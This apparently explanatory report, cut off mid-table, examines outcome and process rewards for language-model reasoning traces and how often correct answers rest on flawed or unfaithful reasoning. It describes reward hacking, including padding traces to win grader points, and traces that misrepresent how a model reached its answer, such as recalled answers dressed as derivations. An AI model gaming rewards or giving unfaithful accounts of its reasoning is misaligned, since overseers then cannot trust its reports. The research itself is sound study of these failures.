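# Does Rewarding a Language Model's Written Reasoning Reduce Shortcuts?

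## Reasoning traces and the two ways to reward them

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Before it answers a hard question, a present-day model usually writes out some working, called its reasoning trace or chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language that lead to the final output. In its example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. A model can answer 11 outright, or it can first write that Roger started with 5, that 2 cans of 3 make 6, and that 5 + 6 = 11. Wei and colleagues got models to write out these steps by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training. Developers now train models to do this. OpenAI's *GPT-6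 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company uses reinforcement learning to get its models to produce a long chain of thought before they respond.

A reasoning trace can contain a false step and still end in the right answer. A model can also write a flawless trace that barely reflects how it got the answer. One response is to reward the reasoning as well as the answer. This may improve the reasoning or only teach the model to write what earns the reward, depending in large part on how the training works.

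### Imitation and reinforcement learning

The simplest way to teach a model to reason is to train it on examples of reasoning. For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) collected about 8,500 school mathematics problems, each with a solution that a person had written in ordinary language. This dataset, GSM8K, became a standard test. Fine-tuning on such solutions continues the model's original training on new text. It adjusts the network's weights to make each token of the written solution more probable, given the problem and the preceding tokens. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) classes this as process-based training because the model learns to imitate the working as well as the answer. The method is expensive because people have to write the solutions. *DeepSeek-R1*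 (DeepSeek, 2025) also objects that human examples limit what a model trained to replicate them can do.

Reinforcement learning doesn't use worked examples. The model writes its own attempts, and a program checks them. This suits mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is often much easier than demonstrating a method. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this kind of training, has the motto "check the destination, skip the path". In each round, as *ReSyn* (2026) describes it, the training program picks a question, the model writes several candidate solutions, and a verifier marks each one 1 or 0. The program then adjusts the model's weights to make the solutions marked 1 more probable and those marked 0 less probable.

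DeepSeek's R1-Zero model makes a convenient worked case. For each question DeepSeek sampled 16 solutions, gave solution $i$ a reward $r_i$, and computed its "advantage", a measure of how much better it did than the other attempts at the same question:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions reach the right answer. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update raises or lowers the probability of the whole solution, so a wrong line in a solution that reached the right answer also becomes more probable. DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and a fixed layout, and did not constrain the content of the reasoning. Its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would keep the model from finding better ones.

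Imitation and reinforcement learning overlap. In one setup from Uesato and colleagues, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers discarded those with wrong answers and trained the model on the rest by ordinary fine-tuning. The model was imitating its own solutions, selected by whether their final answers were correct. For this report's question, the choice of algorithm matters less than what the score depends on.

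### One problem, two rewards

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it, for a problem $x$ and an answer $y$, as

$$R_{\text{out}}(x,y)=\mathbf{1}\{\text{Verifier}(x,y)=\text{correct}\}$$

where the right-hand side equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 if it does not. A process reward depends on the quality of the trace. If the trace has $T$ steps, and $r_t$ is the score of step $t$ in the light of the problem and the steps so far, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* simply adds up the scores:

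$$R_{\text{process}}=r_1+r_2+\dots+r_T$$

Suppose pens come in boxes of 12. A teacher buys 3 boxes and gives 2 pens to each of 10 pupils. How many pens remain?

| | Sound solution | Flawed solution |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 3 boxes of 12 pens make 36 pens. | 3 boxes of 12 pens make 26 pens. |
| Step 2 | 10 pupils with 2 pens each take 20 pens. | 10 pupils take 10 pens. |
| Step 3 | 36 − 20 = 16 pens remain. | 26 − 10 = 16 pens remain. |
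| Outcome reward | 1 | 1 |
| Process reward, one point per valid step | 3 | 1 |

The multiplication slip takes away ten pens, and misreading the handout adds them back. Step 3 of the flawed solution earns its point because it follows from the two lines above it. Other marking schemes are harsher. Annotators for Uesato and colleagues marked the first major mistake, and every step from there on counted as wrong, so the flawed solution would earn no points. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, scored a whole solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step is correct. With estimates of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.90 for its three steps, the flawed solution would score 0.0045, while a sound one with 0.95 at each step would score 0.86.

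Real cases are messier than the pens example. Uesato and colleagues show one that they chose for its bad reasoning. In the problem, a man called Tyrion changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model correctly finds that he uses 6 masks a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies 6 by 2, and gets 12, the correct total for two days.

A simple program can check whether a final answer of 16 matches the reference answer, but it can't mark free-form sentences about pens. The step scores therefore usually come from a process reward model, a second language model trained to score each step, in early work using labels from human annotators. An outcome reward is sparse, giving one number for a solution that may run to thousands of tokens, but it is hard to cheat if the verifier is trustworthy. A process reward gives much more information about where a solution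 went wrong, but it depends on the judgement of a model that can be mistaken, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out.

Training on results alone caused problems well before language models wrote reasoning traces. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls a decision rule a shortcut if it does well on the standard test but fails when conditions change. The classic medical case comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which trained image networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the X-rays from one system and 1.2% of those from the other. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of the sick above the healthy. It scored 0.815 on X-rays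 from a third system. A rule that used only the hospital system an X-ray came from would have scored 0.861 on the first test. A separate network could identify the hospital system almost without error, partly from a metal token that technicians place at the corner of the image. When Zech and colleagues evened out the pneumonia rates in the training data, the drop at the third system disappeared, which is good evidence that the original network had been using signs of the hospital as a stand-in for signs of disease. The training labels distinguished only right diagnoses from wrong ones, regardless of how the network reached them. For models that write out their reasoning, a shortcut is any way of getting the answer, or the reward, that bypasses the reasoning the task was meant to require.

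### The argument for rewarding the steps

On 31 May 2023, in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, OpenAI proposed rewarding a model for each correct reasoning step rather than only for its final answer. In its tests, graders trained on human labels for individual steps picked out correct solutions more often than graders trained on final answers alone. OpenAI also argued that rewarding steps directly trains a model to produce "a chain-of-thought that is endorsed by humans", whereas rewarding outcomes may reward a bad process and is harder to scrutinise. It added that nobody knew how far its results would apply beyond mathematics.

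About a year earlier, the research organisation Ought had made a general case for the idea in *The spectrum* (2022), with the James Webb Space Telescope as one example. Engineers expected the telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, even though they hadn't seen similar telescopes succeed. Ought wanted people to be able to trust AI systems on the same grounds, especially for tasks such as long-range forecasting, where outcomes arrive too late to learn from.

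Set out in full, the argument for rewarding a model's written steps needs four premises:

1. An outcome reward cannot distinguish sound from unsound reasoning that ends in the same answer.
2. A grader that reads the trace can.
3. A model trained against that grader will reason soundly, and will not merely write what the grader likes.
4. The written reasoning is what produces the answer.

For any single pair of solutions, the claim about outcome rewards is true by definition. Cobbe and colleagues noted in 2021 that some solutions reach the correct answer by flawed reasoning and so pass their check. It is less clear how much this matters over a whole course of training. If the teacher has 12 pupils instead of 10, the flawed method gives 26 − 12 = 14, but the right answer is 12. Errors that cancel in one problem seldom cancel in many, so outcome rewards over many problems indirectly favour sound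 methods. Uesato and colleagues also make this point. They expect rewarding correct answers to improve reasoning more in mathematics than elsewhere, because in other domains bad conduct can raise the score. For example, an assistant rewarded for user satisfaction might manipulate its users into reporting more of it. The failure of outcome rewards to detect flawed reasoning is most serious where an unsound method works reliably.

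Any attentive reader can catch the slip in 3 × 12, so step-level feedback is clearly useful here. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), a theoretical paper, lists as one advantage of this feedback its ability to correct an agent that goes wrong midway and still reaches the right answer. But the grader has to understand the step. Uesato and colleagues give the example of chip design, where a developer can score a finished layout by its area and power consumption but needs detailed expert knowledge to judge the separate design decisions. The advantage of grading steps over checking answers is therefore most reliable in school mathematics, and it shrinks as problems approach the limit of what the grader can follow.

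In OpenAI's own experiment, the model that wrote the solutions stayed fixed. Lightman and colleagues used their process reward model only to choose the best of many finished solutions, and deliberately left reinforcement learning for later. OpenAI's sentence about what process supervision trains a model to write was therefore a forecast, which this experiment did not test. Training changes the model that writes the solutions, pushing it towards whatever scores highly, including text that the grader scores highly by mistake. Raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage is called reward hacking. It is possible even with the plain sum in the formula above, since a model could pad its solution with true but unnecessary steps and gain a point for each. DeepSeek did not use learned outcome or process graders for its reasoning tasks, on the ground that they are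 susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training.

Ought had argued nearly the reverse, that supervising process avoids the danger of models gaming the measures. Uesato and colleagues explain that if people score each action on its own merits, a model gains nothing by arranging for favourable results later, so training does not select for tampering with those results. That is a real advantage, but it does not change the model's incentive to please whoever scores the step.

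Everything so far concerns the text of the trace, which may not show how the model reached its answer. Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought "an interpretable window" into a model's behaviour that suggests how it might have reached its answer, but they acknowledged that fully explaining the underlying computation remained an open question. Uesato and colleagues wrote that the trace need not represent the model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in the network's activations. This problem hardly arose for the systems Ought had in mind, in which separate components would turn a question into search queries, extract the relevant passages and summarise them, each using the previous component's output as its input. A language model that writes a trace is a single network. Each token it writes becomes input for the tokens that follow, but the network need not use that input. For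 example, a model that saw the pens problem during training might be able to produce 16 from memory. It could still write out the sound solution and earn all three points for it, even though the trace would not show how it got the answer.

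## What "good reasoning" can mean: valid, faithful or sufficient

If a model remembers the answer 16 and then writes out a sound solution to the pens problem, the solution is valid but doesn't show how the model got the answer. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, recommend judging reasoning by its validity and faithfulness as well as by the final answer. Other researchers measure whether the model's answer depends on the written reasoning, and whether a reader could get the answer from it. Rewarding one of these properties can leave the others unchanged.

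### Four properties of a trace

A step is valid if it follows from the problem and the steps before it, so a valid step can still be false. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a trace that calculates how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The trace puts the launch in 1992, two years too late, and then subtracts 1992 from 2025. The subtraction is valid because it follows from the date the trace gave, even though that date is wrong. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) calls a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. Some sentences, such as "Let us consider this approach", make no checkable claim, so they are neither valid nor invalid.

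A trace is faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. Reading the trace cannot settle this, because a convincing trace may misrepresent the model's internal workings. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) therefore separates faithfulness from plausibility. One test, set out in *Position* (2026), is to change a factor that the trace presents as decisive and see whether the model then behaves as the trace implies. If the trace multiplies 3 boxes by 12 pens, adding a fourth box should raise the answer from 16 to 28. If the model still answers 16, it was not relying on that multiplication.

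A model could pass this test without using its trace if the network had already done the same multiplication in its activations. Causal importance is a separate measure of how much the answer changes when someone cuts the trace short. A trace is sufficient if a reader can recover the answer from it without seeing the question.

A trace can have any one of these properties without the other three. Each invented example below ends in 16, the correct answer to the pens problem, and includes an account of how the model got there, because the trace alone would not show it.

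| The only property it has | Trace | How the model reached 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The pens left over are the pens bought minus the pens handed out. | It remembered the answer. |
| Faithfulness | I remember this puzzle, so the answer I remember must be right. | It remembered the answer. |
| Causal importance | Three boxes hold 26 pens, so my first guess was too low. | The prompt mentioned a professor's guess of 16. Writing this line tipped the model from its own guess of 6 to the professor's. |
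| Sufficiency | 3 boxes make 26 pens. 10 pupils take 10 pens. 26 − 10 pens remain. | It remembered the answer. |

Real traces can be as empty as the one in the top row. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, had to solve a 4 × 4 sudoku. Its whole trace was a statement that it would deduce the missing numbers by making each row, column and block contain each digit once.

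### Flawed positives and the trace error rate

For training on outcome rewards, the troublesome solutions are those with a right answer and a wrong step. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, define them formally. Let $\hat a$ be the model's answer, $a^*$ the reference answer and $s_1,\dots,s_T$ the steps of the trace. The solution is a flawed positive if

$$\hat a=a^{*}\quad\text{and}\quad s_t\text{ is invalid for at least one }t\in\{1,\dots,T\}$$

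The flawed pens solution from the previous section qualifies because of its first two steps. The trace error rate is the share of correct-answer solutions that are flawed positives:

$$\text{trace error rate}=\frac{\text{number of flawed positives}}{\text{number of solutions with a correct final answer}}$$

Uesato and colleagues leave wrong answers out of the trace error rate because a program can easily filter them out, but that filter would miss flawed reasoning that reaches a right answer. This makes the rate hard to use for comparing models of different ability. Suppose one model solves 50 of 100 problems, 5 of them with flawed reasoning, and a better model solves 80, 12 with flawed reasoning. The trace error rate rises from 10% to 15%, even though the number of sound solutions rises from 45 to 68.

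The rate also depends on people agreeing about what counts as an error, and they agree much less when the answer is correct. Uesato and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.915 when raters located the first wrong step in the solutions used to train the step grader, but 0.34 when they judged whether the whole trace behind a correct answer was right. Part of the drop is statistical, since kappa tends to be low when almost every case gets the same verdict, and the researchers had removed unreliable raters before calculating the 0.915. Uesato and colleagues also attribute the drop to the mistakes themselves, which are usually clear-cut behind a wrong answer but can be subtle behind a right one.

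### Calculating causal importance

Yu and colleagues measure causal importance by interrupting the model. They keep only the first $k$ tokens of the trace, make the model answer at that point, and record the probability $p_k$ that it gives to the answer it originally reached. With the full trace of $T$ tokens, that probability is $p_T$. The score is the average divergence between the two:

$$\text{causal importance}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

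JS stands for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, the original answer and anything else, so the calculation needs only the uncertainty of a weighted coin, $H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$:

$$\text{JS}(p,q)=H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)-\frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}$$

The result, in bits, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 when one makes certain what the other rules out.

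Suppose there are four cut-off points, the last being the full trace. If the chance of the final answer is 0.9 at all four, every divergence is 0 and so is the average. The model was as sure of its answer after a quarter of the trace as at the end. Now suppose the chances are instead 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

| Part of the trace kept | Chance of the final answer | Divergence from 0.9 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
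| First quarter | 0.1 | 0.531 |
| First half | 0.1 | 0.531 |
| First three quarters | 0.5 | 0.147 |
| All of it | 0.9 | 0 |

The average is (0.531 + 0.531 + 0.147 + 0) / 4, or about 0.30 bits. Most of the model's confidence came from the second half of what it wrote.

Yu and colleagues read a score near 0 as a sign that the model had effectively decided on its answer before it started writing. This reading is reasonable for short traces but riskier for long ones. If a model finds its answer early and then spends thousands of tokens checking it, the average will be low no matter how much the model needed the early part. For example, chances of 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 give an average of only 0.13, although the second quarter of the trace raised the chance from 0.1 to 0.9. Yu and colleagues treat averages below 0.15 as low in one of their analyses.

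### Testing sufficiency

To test sufficiency, Yu and colleagues bring in a second model as a verifier, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. They delete the final answer wherever it appears word for word in the trace. They then ask the verifier for the answer twice, once with the question and the trace and once with the trace alone. Their instructions tell it to follow the trace exactly, to use no outside knowledge, and to reply "no answer found" if it gets stuck. If $q$ is the question, $t'$ the trace without its answer and $\hat y$ the verifier's reply, then

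$$\text{sufficiency}=\mathbf{1}\{\hat y(t')=\hat y(q,t')\}$$

The score is 1 if the two replies match and 0 if they differ.

The verifier can finish the subtraction 36 − 20 in the sound pens solution with or without the question. If a trace only defines the leftover pens as those bought minus those handed out, the verifier might work out 16 when it has the question, but it cannot without the question.

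Yu and colleagues call the test permissive because it depends only on the verifier's final replies. A trace can omit necessary steps and still pass if the verifier fills the gaps, and a more capable verifier will probably fill larger ones. Replacing gpt-4o-mini with gpt-4.1-mini as the verifier made almost no difference (the scores had a correlation of 0.97), but these are similar models from the same company. A model could also pass by copying the question into its trace, so Yu and colleagues built a stricter version of the test that also removes paraphrases of the question.

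Taken literally, the formula also gives a score of 1 to a trace so empty that the verifier replies "no answer found" both times. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, avoid this by separating sufficiency from completeness. They call a trace sufficient if an outside model that reads it has little uncertainty left about the answer. They call it complete if the question adds almost nothing to what the trace reveals about the answer, and they note that uninformative outputs can meet this condition trivially. The matching-replies test is closer to completeness than to sufficiency, so scores from different papers may not be comparable even when they share a name.

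### Four hard cases

Suppose a model remembers the answer to a competition problem it has seen before and writes a correct proof of it. Every step holds, so this is not a flawed positive, and the proof is complete, so it is also sufficient. But its causal importance is close to 0, and it is unfaithful if the model presents it as the way it found the answer. The proof is enough for someone who only wants a proof, but it shows very little about how the model would handle an unfamiliar problem. If the goal is to learn that, the recall is a shortcut.

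Researchers can look for recall by testing how early the answer is available. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, interrupted two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, partway through their reasoning and made them answer. They also trained probes, small classifiers that predict the final answer from the network's activations. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses a simple kind of probe. The researchers record the activations just before the reasoning begins and average them separately for questions the model goes on to answer yes and questions it goes on to answer no. They then use the difference between the two averages to predict the model's answers to new questions.

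On multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, Boppana and colleagues used probes to predict the models' answers with high accuracy from the beginning of the trace, well before another model could predict them from the text. This gap was much smaller on graduate-level science questions, especially for DeepSeek-R1. But being able to predict an answer early does not prove that the model decided early. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports that a probe placed just before the model mentions a possible answer may be detecting that upcoming mention rather than the final choice.

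*Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2025) describes a more direct test. The experimenters fine-tune a model to remember one wrong answer, add a misleading cue for a different wrong answer to its reasoning trace, and see which of the two it gives.

Uesato and colleagues asked one of their models how much water a leaking boat would take on at 2 litres for every 10 feet rowed. The model divided 2 by 10 but wrote that the boat was taking in 0.2 litres "for every 10 feet" instead of "for every foot". Its final answer of 16 litres was right. This is a flawed positive because the sentence is false, and the annotation rules of Uesato and colleagues make no exception for harmless errors. The error doesn't show whether the trace is faithful or whether the model used it.

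Ding and colleagues found that many judge models put too much weight on minor faults such as unsimplified fractions. Writing 2/4 for 1/2 is inelegant but not an error, so a judge that flags it as one is wrong by the formal definition. A wrong unit is an error, but it is far less worrying than two errors that happen to cancel, and a trace error rate counts them equally.

Models trained by reinforcement learning often try an approach, abandon it when it fails and start again. If a trace starts from the assumption that $x=3$, reaches a contradiction and drops the assumption, every line may be valid, because each follows from that assumption. But a trace that includes the line 3 × 12 = 26 and corrects it ten lines later contains an invalid step, so the whole solution is a flawed positive under the formal definition, even though the answer no longer depends on the mistake.

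Annotation schemes disagree about how to label the steps after such a mistake. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* counts every later step as wrong. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, mark later steps as wrong only while they build on the mistake, and as correct once the trace repairs it or starts a sound new approach. Both schemes still mark the original mistake as wrong, and *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) instructs its judge model to do the same.

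The choice affects how graders behave. Yang and colleagues tested three open process reward models on solutions with correct answers. The best one judged 98% of error-free solutions accurately, and 88% of solutions that contained a corrected mistake. For the other two, accuracy fell from 93% to 59% and from 79% to 27%. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), annotators labeled the correctness and usefulness of each section of reasoning separately, which distinguishes correct but useless sections from errors.

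An answer should be judged well supported or not by whether it still depends on the bad step. By that test a repaired mistake is not a flaw, although a plain trace error rate would count it as an error. The abandoned attempt doesn't make the trace unfaithful either. The judging instructions in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) allow for traces that truthfully show flawed but genuine reasoning, and deleting the failed attempt would make the trace a less accurate record of the search. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where their probes also showed large shifts in the model's confidence, which suggests that many such passages reflect real uncertainty.

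A mathematician who knows that the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$ might write, without showing any work, that the odd numbers from 1 to 99 add up to 2,500. This step is valid in the strict logical sense, but so is a trace that gives only the correct answer to an arithmetic problem. Graders therefore also need a standard for how much justification a step requires.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts a step as erroneous if it lacks a justification that the solution needs, and Ding and colleagues include jumps in reasoning among their flawed patterns. Under these rules, whether the mathematician's line is flawed depends on whether the reader needs the result explained. The line would pass the sufficiency test if the rest of the trace leads to the answer, and it may also be faithful if the model knows the rule.

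Even experts find it hard to apply a common standard. Zheng and colleagues gave mathematicians with doctoral-level training a model's solution and a reference solution, and asked them to find the earliest error. Among the olympiad-level solutions eventually labelled as erroneous, the first three annotators all agreed on only about half. If fewer than three of five annotators agreed, the researchers discarded the solution, and they discarded about 30% of solutions overall. The disagreements concerned errors of every kind, not only missing steps. Because the most disputed solutions were discarded, the published labels come from the clearer cases.

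### What each measure cannot detect

The trace error rate cannot detect written reasoning that the model never used. A model that recalled every answer and attached a correct proof to each would score 0%. Tests of faithfulness can miss false steps, and they cover only the influences that the experimenter thought to vary. For example, a model might adjust its answer correctly when a fourth box of pens is added to the problem, while its written reasoning omits that it also gave weight to a professor's guess.

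Causal importance does not measure whether an answer is correct, because its formula does not include the reference answer. It can also miss an influence from the prompt that the trace leaves out, as in the professor example in the table. A related measure has even ranked two models in the wrong order. Jia and colleagues added hints to difficult science questions and kept the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Four stronger models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of its cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Yet blocking access to the trace changed Qwen3-8B's answers less, which would suggest that it relied less on its reasoning. The experiment compared only two models and removed the whole trace at once instead of cutting it at many points, but the result is still a good reason not to treat causal importance as a direct measure of faithfulness.

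A sufficiency test can't detect a false argument that leads clearly to the right answer. Yu and colleagues print a trace from one of their trained models as an example of longer and clearer reasoning. The problem asks for the area of the region where $y\ge|x|$ and $y\le 3-|x|$, which is a square with an area of 4.5. The model instead describes a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, and calculates ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5. A reader without the question could easily recover the answer from that line, and an outcome reward would give the trace full marks.

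## How often correct answers come with flawed reasoning

Solutions like that one, which reach the right answer through a wrong argument, are rare on easy problems and common on hard ones. Zheng and colleagues collected solutions from twelve open Qwen and Llama models for the ProcessBench dataset. The table shows how expert annotators judged the solutions with correct final answers.

| Source of the problems | Correct answers | With a wrong step | Trace error rate |
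|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH (competitions) | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiads) | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

All the models had higher rates on harder problems, and none did notably worse than the rest.

Part of this rise is arithmetic. Suppose a model reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning in 5% of its attempts, whatever the problem. If it also reaches the answer through sound reasoning in 90% of attempts at easy problems, 5 of every 95 correct answers rest on flawed reasoning, or about 5%. If it reasons soundly to the answer in only 5% of attempts at hard problems, half of its correct answers there rest on flawed reasoning. The share rises because the model finds fewer sound solutions, even though it reaches correct answers through flawed reasoning just as often.

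DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two later open models trained by reinforcement learning on outcome rewards, did no better on olympiad problems. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset of their solutions called MathOlympiadEval. The problems came from the preliminary round of the China Mathematical Olympiad, from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and from OpenMathReasoning, a training dataset that draws on an online forum. On the 146 problems that ask for a value instead of a proof, the models gave 117 correct answers. Graduate students with competition experience found sound reasoning behind 58 of them (49.6%). They found it behind none of the 13 correct answers to IMO problems.

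The zero partly reflects a strict standard, because Guo and colleagues count a missing justification as a flaw. In many olympiad problems, the answer is much easier to guess than to prove. A model that works out a few small cases, finds the pattern and states the answer has left out most of the solution, though it may not have written anything false. The annotators classed 34.1% of the flawed solutions as guesses and 59.8% as logical fallacies. The other 6% or so were calculation errors, circular arguments and mishandled inequalities. In the solutions sampled from OpenMathReasoning, the flawed share is probably 42.3%. Guo and colleagues write that 57.7% contain flaws, but their results table gives that figure as the share of correct answers with sound reasoning.

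### Small models at the edge of their ability

Deng (2026) reports a much higher figure in *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts*, a study of a new way to train Mathstral-7B, a small open model. Deng tested the original Mathstral, two versions trained on outcome rewards, and an even smaller Qwen model on 90 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Each model attempted each problem 4,096 times.

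Deng then audited 239 solutions with correct answers. Of these, 174 were the newly trained model's solutions to problems at least one of the other models had never solved. The other 65 were the other models' solutions to problems the new model had never solved. Two judge models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, read the solutions independently and agreed on 228. A further run of Claude and a manual review settled the remaining 11. The answer depended on a flawed step in 231 of the 239 solutions (96.7%).

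In one problem, rolls of a die give coins to Alice, Bob or Carol, and the solver has to find the probability that Alice and Bob each get two coins before Carol gets any. The original Mathstral adds 1/9, 1/18 and 1/18 and gets 7/18, although the sum is 2/9. It then multiplies 7/18 by 1/27 and writes 7/54, which is the correct answer to the problem, although the product is 7/486.

Luck is enough to explain this. The model gave the right answer 6 times in 4,096 attempts, and guessing whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would be right about 4 times. Deng selected problems that at least one of the models had failed thousands of times, so the 96.7% isn't a general rate for small models, let alone large ones.

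A flawed solution can also reach the correct answer through a shortcut rather than by luck. One problem concerns the divisors of $17017^{17}$. The solver has to count those that are 5 more than a multiple of 12, and give the last three digits of the count. The newly trained model got this right in 74 of 4,096 attempts, far above chance, but only 5 of those solutions were rigorous. The number has $18^4$ divisors, and dividing any of them by 12 leaves a remainder of 1, 5, 7 or 11. A solver who assumes that the four remainders are equally common gets $18^4/4=26{,}244$, whose last three digits, 244, are the right answer. An outcome reward would give that solution full credit every time, even though it never proves the assumption.

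### Six kinds of flaw

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) classified correct answers with flawed reasoning by how the model reached the right answer despite its mistake. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on outcome rewards and collected four of its solutions to each of 170 competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the categories, then four doctoral students checked the solutions and refined the categories. In the paper's comparison of human and model verdicts, the annotators found flawed reasoning behind 152 of this model's 403 correct answers, or 38%.

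| Type of flaw | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | Dividing by $x$ without checking that $x$ is not 0, when the solution happens to be $x=2$. |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. |
| Inductive overgeneralization | 21 | Checking that $n^2+n$ is even for $n$ = 1, 2 and 3, and declaring it even for all $n$. |
| Miracle steps | 21 | Writing $x=1003$, the right answer, after some confused lines that do not lead to it. |
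| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assuming that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral, which turns out to be true. |
| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | Finding $x=-5$ instead of 5 when the question asks for $\lvert x\rvert$. |

Some categories are more worrying than others. Most solutions that neglect a precondition need only one more line, such as a note that $x$ cannot be 0. The flawed pens solution, whose method was nearly right, would probably fall under outcome irrelevance, because Mang and colleagues told their judge model to put errors that cancel out in that category.

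An answer that is right by numerical coincidence can come from a much deeper confusion. One printed solution is for a problem in which each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2, and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The model tried to undo six rounds but counted each movement as a full round, so it undid only two. Two rounds return any point to where it was, and so do six, so the answer was right. With an odd number of rounds, the correct answer would have been a different point.

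In a miracle step, a solution reaches the right answer without deriving it from the written reasoning. The instructions to the judge model describe a solution that sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get $x=-827$, and then states the correct answer, $x=73$, in the next line. Mang and colleagues suspected that the model writing the solution already had the answer.

### Does the model remember the answer?

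To test this suspicion, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without writing any reasoning. They used beam search, a procedure that extends many partial outputs at once and keeps the most probable ones, to list 64 candidate answers to each problem. The list included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It included the correct answer for 83% of problems where the model had written a miracle step, compared with 63% of problems where the model's reasoning had other kinds of flaws.

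Random guessing would do far worse. On an AIME problem, 64 different random guesses would include the answer only 6.4% of the time, and OlympiadBench answers can be formulas, intervals or functions. Mang and colleagues also doubt that the problems were easy, since the model solved fewer than 20% of the competition-level ones at the first attempt, even with written reasoning. They think some of the questions and answers were probably in the model's original training data. The model could then recall the correct answer even when its derivation was failing.

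That explanation fits the figures, but so do others. Getting the answer onto a list of 64 is much easier than getting it right at the first attempt, so the 20% figure is not a fair comparison. For one AIME problem with the answer 809, the list also included 807, 808 and 810, which suggests estimation at least as much as memory. The network may also do part of the calculation in its activations. Even where the model could recall the answer, the experiment does not show that it used that memory when it wrote the miracle step. Some problems may be both easier to answer without written working and harder to explain. Mang and colleagues call the link to memorisation correlational.

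Problems published after a model's training are a cleaner test of whether recall explains flawed positives. Deng's problems included the 2025 and 2026 AIME exams, which came out after the training data for Mathstral-7B and the smaller Qwen model. Both the original Mathstral and the newly trained version still reached correct answers to some of these problems through flawed reasoning. Recall therefore cannot be the only source of flawed positives, though it may still explain many of the miracle steps in Qwen3-4B.

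A model can more easily reach a right answer without sound reasoning when there are few possible answers to guess from. A blind guess is right a quarter of the time on a four-option question, but only one time in a thousand on the AIME, a mathematics competition. In *Gazal-R1*, a company report on a medical model, Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) warn that a model trained on multiple-choice questions may reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning. This warning is not a measurement of how often that happens.

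### The strongest models of 2025 and 2026

Mang and colleagues also gave 32 questions to four leading models of 2025. Each model answered each question once, and human annotators read the solutions.

| Model | Correct answers | With flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 (14%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 (30%) |
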